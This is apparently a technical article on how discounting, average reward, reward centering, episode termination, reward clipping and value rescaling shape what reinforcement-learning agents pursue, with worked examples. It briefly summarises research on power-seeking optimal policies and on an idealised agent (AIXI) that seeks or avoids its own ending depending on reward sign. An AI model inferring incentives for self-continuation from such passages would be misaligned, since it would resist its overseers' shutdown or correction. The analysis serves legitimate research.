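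Two further assumptions limit how far the theorems apply to real systems. "Most reward functions" refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, but designers don't assign rewards at random. The theorems also concern optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect the main conclusions to hold for them too. Turner's dissertation extends the results to a wide range of other decision procedures.

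Turner has since become more critical of the approach. In a note added to the blog post in 2023, Turner says the post's narrow technical claims are correct but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Turner recommends reading *Reward is not the optimization target* instead.

This criticism matters for any proposal to make AI systems safer by lowering gamma. A lower gamma reduces the value of long-term options for an optimal agent, but the theorems do not show that a trained network will plan over the same horizon as the algorithm that trained it.

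### Average reward instead of discounting

The main alternative to discounting is to judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. In the build-or-collect example, collecting averages 1 and building averages 2, because 20 steps without reward make no difference in the long run. An agent that maximizes average reward would build the machine even if it took 20,000 steps. It still prefers more reward, but no longer prefers it sooner. The average also has a ceiling, since it cannot exceed the largest single reward.

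*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff et al., 2019) argues that average reward is the better objective for tasks with no natural end. Discounted values compare policies state by state, so one policy may be better from some states and worse from others. At least one policy is best from every state, but a neural network may be unable to represent it. Discounting then provides no general way to choose the best policy among those the network can represent. Average reward gives each policy a single number, so policies can always be ranked.

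The two approaches agree when gamma is high enough, which means above 0.966 in the build-or-collect example. But Naik and colleagues point out that the necessary value depends on the task and is hard to estimate in advance, and that most algorithms become less stable as gamma approaches 1.

Learning also takes longer as gamma approaches 1. Chen and colleagues show that a standard planning method, which updates every value on each pass, needs a number of passes roughly proportional to 1/(1 − gamma). Reducing an error from 100 to 1 takes at most about 460 passes when gamma is 0.99, while reducing an error from 1,000 to 1 can take about 6,900 when gamma is 0.999. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that over long horizons the differences between action values may become too small for a neural network to learn reliably.

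### Reward centering

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows why large values of gamma make these differences hard to learn. In one example, an agent goes around a loop of three states, A, B and C. It earns 3 for leaving A and nothing for the other two moves, an average of 1 per step. With gamma at 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Nearly all of each value is the same constant, the average reward divided by 1 − gamma, which is 100 here. This constant doesn't help the agent choose between states, but the network still has to learn it. Subtracting it leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

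Reward centering removes the constant during training. In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps a running average of the rewards and subtracts it from each new one:

average ← average + beta × (r − average)

target = r − average + gamma × v(next state)

Here beta is a small number that sets how quickly the average changes. Naik and colleagues tested a more refined version on a task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a limited number of servers. Accepted jobs pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. With gamma at 0.99, the learned values had a typical size of 267.91 without centering and 0.42 with it. At 0.999, the figures were 1,434.47 and 0.51. As gamma approached 1, performance got worse without centering but not with it.

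Later work confirms that centering often helps, but the choice of gamma still matters. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) applied centering to several algorithms on simulated robotics tasks and found average improvements in reward per step of about 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that performance with centering still declined on some tasks when gamma was large.

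### Why a moving baseline is not a target

An agent trained with reward centering learns from how far each reward is above or below the agent's average reward. This resembles a setpoint because it involves a reference level and a measured difference from it, but the algorithm doesn't use that difference the way a setpoint controller would.

Suppose an agent has received a reward of 1 per step for so long that its running average is 1 and its centered rewards are 0. It then tries an action that gives a reward of 2. The centered reward is 1, so the algorithm raises its estimate of that action's value. If the agent keeps taking the action and beta is 0.1, the average rises to 1.1 after one step and about 1.65 after ten, and approaches 2. Returning to the old action would then give a centered reward of about −1. An agent with a setpoint of 1 would instead have returned to the old action.

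A thermostat changes the temperature of the room to match its setting, while centering changes the setting to match the room.

An older algorithm called R-learning uses a similar baseline without discounting. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that R-learning compares rewards with the policy's average reward, and that its objective is to maximize this same average. The baseline therefore rises as the agent improves.

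Even a fixed baseline would not give the agent a target in a task that never ends, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as it did for the water tank. Naik and colleagues note that ordinary algorithms without centering can be seen as using a fixed baseline of zero.

Centering can change which policies are best in tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent receives a reward of -1 on every step until it reaches a goal. Centering would turn each of these rewards into 0, so all policies would be equally good and the agent would have no reason to reach the goal. The agent's indifference would not mean that it had received enough reward.

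Two of the endless tasks in the experiments had a target. In one, the agent moved a puck toward changing goal positions, and in the other it balanced a pendulum upright. In both, the reward fell as the distance from the desired position grew. Centering neither created nor removed these targets.

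## Time limits and episode endings

A time limit caps the return even without discounting. If an episode lasts at most T steps and no reward is larger than Rmax, the return cannot exceed T × Rmax. An agent that can earn up to 1 per step has a maximum return of 100 if it runs for 100 steps without discounting, or if it runs forever with gamma at 0.99. Neither cap gives the agent a reason to stop at some amount. A time limit also changes what the agent learns about the future, and the change depends on how the algorithm treats the last step.

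### One update target for each kind of ending

Termination and truncation both end an episode, but only termination means that there is nothing more to gain. The one-step targets differ accordingly:

target at termination = r

target at truncation = r + gamma × v(next state)

At a truncation, the algorithm uses the same target as it does in the middle of an episode. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step with gamma at 0.99 and has correctly learned that its current state has a value of 100. If a time limit stops the run, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the estimate does not change. An algorithm that treated the cutoff as a termination would use a target of 1 and lower the estimate.

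Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent can cross it at a speed that would soon make it crash, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, so it gives up some reward within the race but drives more safely.

*rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library that computes such targets on graphics processors. After a termination, the library sets the value of the next state to zero. After a truncation, the user has to supply an estimate of that value, because the next entry in the library's memory already belongs to a new episode. Kernbach and colleagues instead let practice runs continue past the official time limit, because ignoring the rewards after an artificial cutoff biases the value estimates.

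### Values that depend on the clock

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed game. The value of a state then depends on how much time is left. An agent that earns 1 per step in an unchanging situation can expect 100 at the start of a 100-step game, 50 halfway through and 1 at the last step.

An agent that cannot observe the time step must use a single estimate for all these moments. Averaging the returns it observed would give 50.5. The one-step update settles at 100, because one step in 100 ends the game and the other 99 lead back to the same situation, so v = 1 + 0.99 × v. The same equation describes an endless run with gamma at 0.99, since discounting affects the expected return in the same way as a 1% chance of ending at each step. The estimate of 100 is correct at the first step, but the true value falls to 1 by the last.

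In 2018, Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents to balance a pole. Agents that received the remaining time as an extra input learned values that declined steadily as the deadline approached, while agents without it learned a constant value. Adding this input improved PPO on many of 19 simulated control tasks. With gamma at 1, PPO often failed badly without it.

In some tasks, an agent cannot act optimally unless it knows how much time is left. The Last Moment problem, from Pardo and colleagues, has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 per step. Jumping with k steps left therefore yields 2 − k in total, which is 1 at the last step, 0 at the one before and −8 with ten steps left. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that does not know the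 time left can do no better than always stay in A.

Their second example is a grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and an episode ends after three steps or at a goal. Agents trained with the same rewards and the same short episodes learned three different policies:

| Agent | Learned policy |
|---|---|
| Sees the clock | Goes to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
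| Does not see the clock, treats cutoffs as terminations | Always heads for the nearest goal, even if it cannot get there |
| Does not see the clock, bootstraps at cutoffs | Always heads for the goal worth 50 |

The agent in the second row overvalues goals that are out of reach. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. From a cell farther away, a move ends the episode a third of the time and otherwise leads to the next cell, so each cell takes on part of the next one's value. With gamma at 0.99, Pardo and colleagues' formula gives about 31 for a cell two moves from the goal, 20 at three moves and 12 at four. The value at four moves is false because no episode lasts long enough to reach the goal from there.

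The agent in the first row sometimes stands still, but only because it cannot reach any reward in time. The third agent passes up the nearby reward of 20 because it learns as if time were unlimited. Even a ten-step walk to the larger goal would have a discounted value of about 36, compared with 19 for stepping into the smaller goal beside the agent.

Seeing the remaining time can also affect how much risk an agent takes. In another task, a car is in a queue nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. PPO agents that could see the remaining time learned to adapt their choice to it and to the remaining distance. Agents that couldn't see it learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

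Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. In 300-step episodes with a visible clock, it learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The fall loses it no reward because the episode ends first. Without the clock and with gamma at 1, the robot learned to stay in one place. It was still collecting the bonus for staying upright at every step, so its staying still doesn't show that it had enough reward.

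### Long-lived behavior from short episodes

Diving at the finish is a poor solution if the designer wants the robot to hop indefinitely, so Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper with bootstrapping at every cutoff. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

No training episode was longer than 200 steps, but the target at step 200 included the estimated value of continuing. The target was higher for a robot in good balance at the cutoff than for one about to topple, because the estimate was learned from what followed similar positions in other episodes. Short episodes therefore need not produce short-lived behavior. Whether an agent can also acquire goals that extend beyond its training episodes is a separate question.

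In another experiment, an agent received a reward of 1 each time it pushed a cube to a target, and a new target then appeared somewhere else. Although training episodes lasted only 50 steps, usually enough for one target, the agent that bootstrapped at cutoffs kept pursuing new targets in 1,000-step tests and reached far more of them than standard PPO did.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that the same change also brought significant improvements with TD3 rather than PPO, especially for simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

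### Setbacks and violations that are only partly endings

A collision that a car can recover from fits neither category. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale model car to race on a real track without human help. After each collision, a fixed controller steered the car back to a drivable position, and the learning agent took over again. Most earlier methods treat such a collision as a termination, so the target leaves out all the reward the car could earn after recovering. Honda and colleagues call this a "hidden collision penalty" because it does not appear in the reward function. The penalty grows as the agent improves, because a car that drives better could earn more after recovering.

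They compared three targets for a collision followed by n steps of recovery:

- Terminal: r
- Time-out: r + gamma × v(state after recovery)
- ReBound: r + gamma^(n + 1) × v(state after recovery)

The ReBound target discounts future value for the time the agent lost while recovering. Recovery took 38 steps on average, so with gamma at 0.99 this target includes about 68% of the future value that the time-out target includes.

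On a simulated copy of the laboratory track, cars trained with ReBound crashed in 3% of test runs, compared with 70% for the terminal target and 100% for the time-out target. Cars trained with the time-out target drove too aggressively because recovery carried no penalty. The terminal target penalized collisions most, but the value network trained on it smoothed out the sharp drop in value just before a crash, where accuracy matters most.

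ReBound combines the corrected target with reward centering. Without reward centering, its average return fell from 139.7 to 47.4, slightly below the terminal method's 52.9. When Honda and colleagues applied ReBound to a different learning algorithm, it raised returns on two of three tracks and lowered them on the third.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, go further and turn termination into a matter of degree. Their method is for limits that an agent should respect at every step, such as the force on a walking robot's joints. Each action has a continuation probability alpha, which is 1 if the action violates no limit and falls toward 0 as the violation gets worse. The algorithm multiplies both the reward and gamma by alpha:

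target = alpha × r + alpha × gamma × v(next state)

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and gamma is 0.99, so its future is worth 100. A single step with alpha at 0.9 reduces this to 90. If alpha were 0.9 at every step, the discount factor would be 0.891, the effective horizon would shrink from 100 steps to about 9, and the value would fall to 8.3. The physical run continues after a violation, but the agent has less to gain from the rest of it.

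Ending an episode when the agent violates a limit gives it a reason to avoid violations only if it would lose future reward. Milosevic and colleagues show that adding a positive constant to every reward gives an agent an extra incentive to survive. They trained a simulated human figure with 90 muscles on a reward of 1 minus its effort. In an endless task with ordinary discounting, adding 1 to every reward would not change the best policy, but here it rewards the figure for staying within its limits.

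### Zero as a dividing line

The same thing happens with ordinary termination, because the algorithm assigns zero value to everything afterward. Ending the episode is therefore worse than continuing if the agent expects positive reward from continuing, and better if it expects negative reward. As a result, the designer's choice of which reward level counts as zero can determine whether an agent seeks an ending or avoids it.

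For example, suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps and there is no discounting. A door opens once, at step 10. Going through it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and there are no other rewards. The designer then adds a constant c to the reward for every step. Leaving now yields 10 + 10c and staying yields 100c, so staying is better if 90c is greater than 10, or c is above about 0.11.

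If the episode instead always lasts 100 steps, the agent keeps receiving c after it goes through the door. Leaving then yields 10 + 100c, which is 10 more than staying, whatever the value of c.

| c | Leave, episode ends | Stay | Leave, episode continues to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

If the door stayed open and still ended the episode, any positive c would make the agent wait until step 100 before leaving. It would collect c for as long as possible and then receive the 10 as well.

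Even when a reward has a setpoint, adding a constant to it can change whether an agent ends the run. In the leaky water tank, the peak reward 1 − abs(x − 60)/60 averaged 0.9815 per step when the agent set the level to 60 liters. Subtracting 1 leaves the setpoint at 60 but lowers the average to −0.0185. Another 100 steps are then worth 98.15 under the first reward and −1.85 under the second, so if the agents could end the run, the first would keep regulating the tank and the second would quit immediately.

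This constant can be arbitrary when an algorithm learns the reward from human judgments. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behavior, and the algorithm assumes they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If two ten-step clips have totals of 3 and 5, adding 1 per step raises the totals to 13 and 15. The difference is still 2, so the predicted preference is the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses this to show that such comparisons may not reveal the best policy in tasks whose length varies.

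*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes fixing the problem by adding endless steps with a reward of 0 after each termination and including them in the learning data. This ties the learned rewards to a fixed zero. The paper also suggests that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

### Survival bias in imitation learning

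In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that the sign of the reward could account for much of what researchers had credited to learning from an expert. In the type of imitation learning they studied, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's. It outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher when a step looks more like the expert's. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so the agent gains from every step that keeps the episode going.

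An agent trained to imitate an expert can earn a higher return by going in a loop than by copying the expert. In an example with two ordinary states and a goal, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With an ideal discriminator, the first move earns about 0.30 and the second about 0.48. Going back from state 2 to state 1 earns almost nothing, since the expert never does it. With gamma at 0.99, copying the expert yields a return of about 0.77, while going back once and repeating the first move before heading for the goal yields about 1.06.

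The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step, so the reward was a positive constant and contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, where falling ends the episode, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score because it learned to stay up, which earned more reward.

The alternative reward log(D) is never positive, so it has the opposite bias and favors ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues propose letting the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the ending, instead of automatically assigning it zero. The agent can then learn whether the expert would consider the ending desirable. On robot-arm tasks that called for speed, the agent with the always-positive reward failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected version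 learned quickly.

Designers sometimes introduce a survival bias deliberately. Reda and colleagues trained a simulated walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step for not falling. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without taking a step, because standing still earned such a high reward. A bonus of 1 produced by far the best walking.

The same distinction appears in the theory of ideal agents. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that death in this sense is equivalent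 to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever.

A version of the agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Subtracting a constant from the rewards can switch the agent from the first behaviour to the second. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would pose its own risks.

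The result depends on treating the missing probability as the probability of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that treating it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural, and they explore other ways of valuing such a future. Ordinary training doesn't have this ambiguity, because the program sets the value after termination to zero.

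AIXI also becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk. It can never observe its own death, so it learns only from histories in which it survived. Similarly, agents in ordinary training never observe what happens after success if their episodes end there.

### What happens after success

When reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent never acts in the situation that follows. The last learning target is just the final reward, r, and the algorithm never uses the network's value estimate for the state after the last action. Researchers often describe termination as entering a state that gives zero reward forever. The algorithm sets that zero by rule and the network doesn't learn it, so it isn't evidence of an agent that has all it needs. If a test let the run continue past the goal, the network would have to extrapolate from earlier states.

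Three agents could behave identically until they reach the goal but differ if the run continues. One might stop, another might stay at the goal, and the third might look for a second goal. If reaching the goal always ended the episode in training, all three would have earned the same return, so the training reward does not favor any of them. The CoinRun agents were in this position. Touching the coin always ended the level, so their training could not have taught them whether to stop at one coin or look for more.

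What an agent does next depends on how its network generalizes. If a second goal looks much like the first, the agent will probably pursue it, because it has learned to pursue goals it sees. Its behavior in a less familiar situation is harder to predict.

Robotics researchers encounter this gap when they want a robot to reach a position and stay there. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent trained only to arrive as fast as possible has no incentive to slow down. In its experiments, a simulated humanoid lunged at the target and fell over when it arrived, and a robot arm overshot its target.

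*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) measured how often agents stayed in a target region after learning only to reach it and avoid obstacles. In a task with a vertical-takeoff aircraft, these agents never stayed, compared with 93.0% for agents trained to stay. In a task where a tractor had to match a harvester's speed and direction, the rates were 73.5% without training to stay and 99.3% with it. An agent that remains at its goal has therefore not necessarily learned to value being there.

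Designers choose the kind of ending to suit the task. *AnyBody* (2025), a set of tests for robot arms, ends its pushing task as soon as the object crosses a line. Its reaching task runs for a fixed time, because the arm is often still moving when it arrives and must learn to hold its position. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar choice. One version of a task gives a reward of 1 for every step in the target region and lasts long enough to make staying there worthwhile. Another gives a reward of −1 for every step and ends when the arm arrives almost at rest.

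A single success rate can hide whether an agent stays in the goal region after reaching it. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports both how often an agent enters the region at least once and how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode it spends there.

To settle what the agent should do after success, the designer has to let the run continue and give the later steps consequences:

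| After the agent reaches the goal | What the reward favors from then on |
|---|---|
| The episode terminates | Nothing, because the agent never acts in these states |
| The run continues with a reward of 0 | No action over any other |
| The run continues and every movement has a cost | Stopping |
| Each step at the goal pays 1 | Staying |
| A new goal appears and pays again | Seeking more |

What happens after success can also change how the agent approaches the goal. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* considers a robot finger that loses reward in proportion to its distance from a goal. If the goal jumps to a new place after each successful reach, success increases the distance and lowers the reward. The finger can then earn more by hovering near the goal without completing the reach. The experimenters switched to a reward of 100 for each completed reach,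 which gave the agent a reason to finish and move on to the next goal.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* counts the goal as reached only after the agent has stayed there for a set number of steps in a row. This teaches the agent to slow down and keep its balance. But the method assumes that the episode then ends, so the agent still gains no experience of what to do afterward.

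## Reward clipping and rescaled values

Discounting and time limits limit the return only if there is a largest possible reward. Reward clipping guarantees one by replacing any reward outside a fixed range, usually −1 to 1, with the nearest end of that range. But clipping can change which behavior earns the highest return.

### Why DQN clipped rewards

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that one learning rate would suit every Atari game. Rewards in Pong never exceed 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling the learning targets quadruples the corrections to the lower layers of the network. A learning rate low enough for a game with large rewards would therefore be far too low for Pong.

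They also measured the typical size of the corrections in 57 Atari games. Leaving aside the most extreme games, these sizes varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping and almost 10,000 with it. Clipping reduced the differences between games but did not remove them, because some games give rewards much more often than others.

### How often instead of how much

If a game awards only whole points and never takes any away, clipping turns every nonzero reward into 1. The agent then maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time.

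Suppose an agent in a maze has time to catch one ghost worth 400 points or eat three pellets worth 10 points each. The ghost is the better choice without clipping, 400 to 30, but clipping reduces each reward to 1, which makes the pellets better, 3 to 1.

Losses can make the distortion worse. An action with a 60% chance of gaining 1 point and a 40% chance of losing 100 loses 39.4 points on average, but after clipping it appears to gain 0.2.

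The total reward after clipping also depends on the timing of points. A 10-point bonus awarded in one step counts as 1, but the same bonus awarded at one point per step over ten steps counts as 10.

### One pin is as good as ten

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins that fall. After clipping, any throw that knocks over at least one pin earns 1, so a policy that always knocks over one pin is as good as one that always bowls a strike.

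Within a single step, clipping therefore creates a plateau, as in the water tank example, where the reward stopped rising at 60 liters. It also gives the agent the same reason to accept a lower average outcome in return for less risk. Suppose a careful bowling throw always knocks over one pin, while a bold throw knocks over all ten 90% of the time and otherwise misses. The bold throw averages 9 pins and the careful throw 1. With rewards clipped at 1, the bold throw is worth 0.9 and the careful throw is still worth 1, so the agent chooses the careful throw.

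Clipping caps the reward for each throw, but the return still grows with every hit. If the game has ten throws and the agent has hit at least one pin on each of the first nine, its return so far is 9, and another hit will make it 10. Apart from discounting, each new reward adds as much as the first. If the total score were capped instead, further throws would be worthless once the agent reached the cap.

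Results from the real Atari bowling game suggest how much clipping can lower an agent's score. Pohlen and colleagues list a score of 30.0 for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that learned from clipped rewards, compared with 35.2 for a random player and 161 for an average human. Their own agent, which learned from the unclipped score, reached 216.3. But clipping may not explain the whole gap, because their agent also learned from human demonstrations.

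### Pop-Art and the return of the real score

van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the real score without unstable learning. Their method, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the numbers that the network has to predict. It keeps a running mean of the learning targets and a running measure of their spread, the standard deviation, and trains the network on

normalized target = (target − mean)/spread

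To recover a value in points, it reverses the calculation:

value = spread × network output + mean

Changing the mean or spread would also change the value of every state, including states about which the agent has learned nothing new. Suppose the mean is 0, the spread is 1 and the network outputs 3 for some state, so its value is 3. The agent then finds large rewards elsewhere, which move the mean to 10 and the spread to 5. If the output stayed at 3, the state's value would jump to 5 × 3 + 10 = 25. Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network so that the output becomes −1.4, which keeps the value at 5 × (−1.4) + 10 = 3.

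A test outside reinforcement learning showed why preserving outputs matters. A network learned to convert binary numbers from 0 to 1,023 into their ordinary values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. With rescaling alone, each large example changed the outputs for the small numbers and increased their errors. Pop-Art learned much better because it preserved those outputs when it rescaled.

Pop-Art also limits its normalized targets. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, the normalized targets stay between −100 and 100, however large the rewards are. This limit doesn't give the agent an amount of reward that counts as enough, because Pop-Art converts the outputs back into points.

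Unlike reward centering, Pop-Art adds back the running average it subtracts from the learning target, so it does not change the value of finishing a task sooner rather than later.

### What changed in the Atari games

van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 games. One used clipping, one used the real score without any rescaling, and one used the real score with Pop-Art. With Pop-Art, the sizes of the corrections varied by a factor of less than 100 across 95% of the games.

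Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human 100%, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%. The two methods did about equally well on the typical game, but Pop-Art scored much higher on Centipede and Gopher and much lower on Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

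In Time Pilot, the agent trained on the real score did worse than the one trained on clipped rewards. The first, the Pop-Art agent, quickly shot the mothership, which earned it many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest discounting as one explanation. With gamma at 0.99, both agents considered only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds, so the Pop-Art agent was maximizing its score over that period rather than over the whole game.

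The clipped agent passed up the large reward for the mothership because many small rewards counted for more. It never stopped shooting, so its indifference to the mothership should not be read as restraint.

Rescaling matters even more when one network has to learn every game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games, with a separate mean and spread for each game. The table shows the agent's median score, with human performance at 100%.

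| | Clipped rewards | Real scores |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned almost nothing in the typical game, because games with large returns dominated the updates. With Pop-Art, removing the clipping made little difference to median performance across games. Clipping had mainly made learning possible, and Pop-Art could do that without changing the objective.

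### Squashing the values

Pohlen and colleagues also kept the real rewards, but they trained the network to store a compressed version of each action value, using the function

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(abs(x) + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

Here sign(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The function shrinks large numbers much more than small ones, but it never becomes flat. It turns 10 into 2.42 and 100 into 10.05. The last term, with the parameter 0.01, limits how steeply the inverse function can rise.

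At each update, the algorithm restores the next state's value to its original scale, adds the reward as usual and compresses the result:

target = h(r + gamma × h⁻¹(q))

Here q is the stored value of the best action in the next state, and h⁻¹ is the inverse of h. If q is 10.05, h⁻¹ turns it back into 100. With a reward of 4 and gamma at 0.99, the sum is 4 + 0.99 × 100 = 103, and the new target is h(103), or 10.23. Researchers call this rule a transformed Bellman operator, after the Bellman equation that one-step updates are based on.

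In a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same result, the stored values converge to exactly h applied to the true values. Because h is an increasing function, an action with a higher true value also has a higher stored value, so the best policy is the same as without compression.

This equivalence fails when outcomes are random, because the algorithm averages the compressed values. Suppose one action yields 50 points for certain and another yields 110 or nothing with equal probability, and the game then ends. The gamble averages 55 points, but h(50) is 6.64 and half of h(110) is only 5.32, so the agent takes the certain 50.

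This resembles the risk aversion that Forethought proposes to train into AIs, but here it is a side effect of a method for stabilizing learning. The effect reverses for losses, so the agent would rather take an even chance of losing 110 points or nothing than lose 50 for certain, although the gamble is worse on average. The agent has no target in either case, since it would always take 51 certain points over 50.

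Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove that the updates still converge in random environments if gamma is small enough, though possibly to values other than h applied to the true values. For their h, the proof requires a gamma below about 0.02, but they used 0.999.

The best agent in "Observe and Look Further" used compressed values and beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. Versions without compression, or with Pop-Art in its place, did significantly worse. The paper suggests that the human demonstrations may have exposed the network to large rewards before Pop-Art's running averages had time to adapt.

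### Which operations preserve the best policy

Compressing a value has a different effect from compressing each reward. Ignoring discounting, a ghost worth 400 points is better than 20 pellets worth 10 each, which total 200. If the designer applies h to every reward, the ghost counts as 23.0 and the pellets as 20 × 2.42 ≈ 48.3, so the pellets appear better. If the algorithm applies h to the totals, the ghost counts as 23.0 and the pellets as 15.2, which keeps them in the right order.

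| Operation | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | No |
| Add the same number to every reward | Yes, if the agent can affect when the run ends |
| Clip each reward | Yes, and it often does |
| Apply h to each reward | Yes |
| Shift and scale the learning targets but preserve the outputs (Pop-Art) | No |
| Apply h to the values | Not in deterministic environments, but it can in random ones |

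The answers in the table are for an agent that learns its values accurately. Even when two methods have the same best policy, an agent can be much more likely to find it with one method than with the other.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) demonstrated this by combining two Atari games. The agent first plays Pong for rewards of 1 and −1. If it scores 10 points, the game switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. An agent with Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond Pong, probably because once the agent reached Atlantis, Pop-Art divided all the targets by a large number and almost erased the differences that mattered in Pong. An agent with compressed values eventually made some progress in Atlantis. Both agents failed at a version of Pong that doubled the rewards with every point the agent scored.

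One solution is to split each reward into parts between −1 and 1, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because 1 + 2 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5. The network learns a separate value for each part and adds these values using the same weights. Each part has a bounded return, as it would with clipping, but the sum still reflects the full difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of 10.

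Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy, but it can stop an agent from learning. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103, a learning rule that another program had discovered, on a simple catching game. The rule carries a memory of its past updates, and an agent using it learned well whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. When the memory was held at zero, the agent still learned with the larger rewards but failed with the smaller ones.

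### What recent agents use

The agent in *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) still clips rewards to between −1 and 1 in Atari games, though not in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. *DNA* (2022) left clipping out of its experiments with PPO and a related algorithm because clipping might bias the agent, and reports that clipping had no advantage over normalizing the rewards.

Many recent agents combine compression with a network that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of values, called bins, instead of a single number. The estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as widely adopted for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

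Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used such bins in DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 compresses some of its inputs with a logarithmic function:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(abs(x) + 1)

Symexp, the inverse of symlog, sets the positions of the bins for rewards and values. The bins run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about −485 million to 485 million, and the gaps between them grow with distance from zero.

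| x | Clipped to [−1, 1] | h(x) | symlog(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.05 | 4.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 199.0 | 9.21 |
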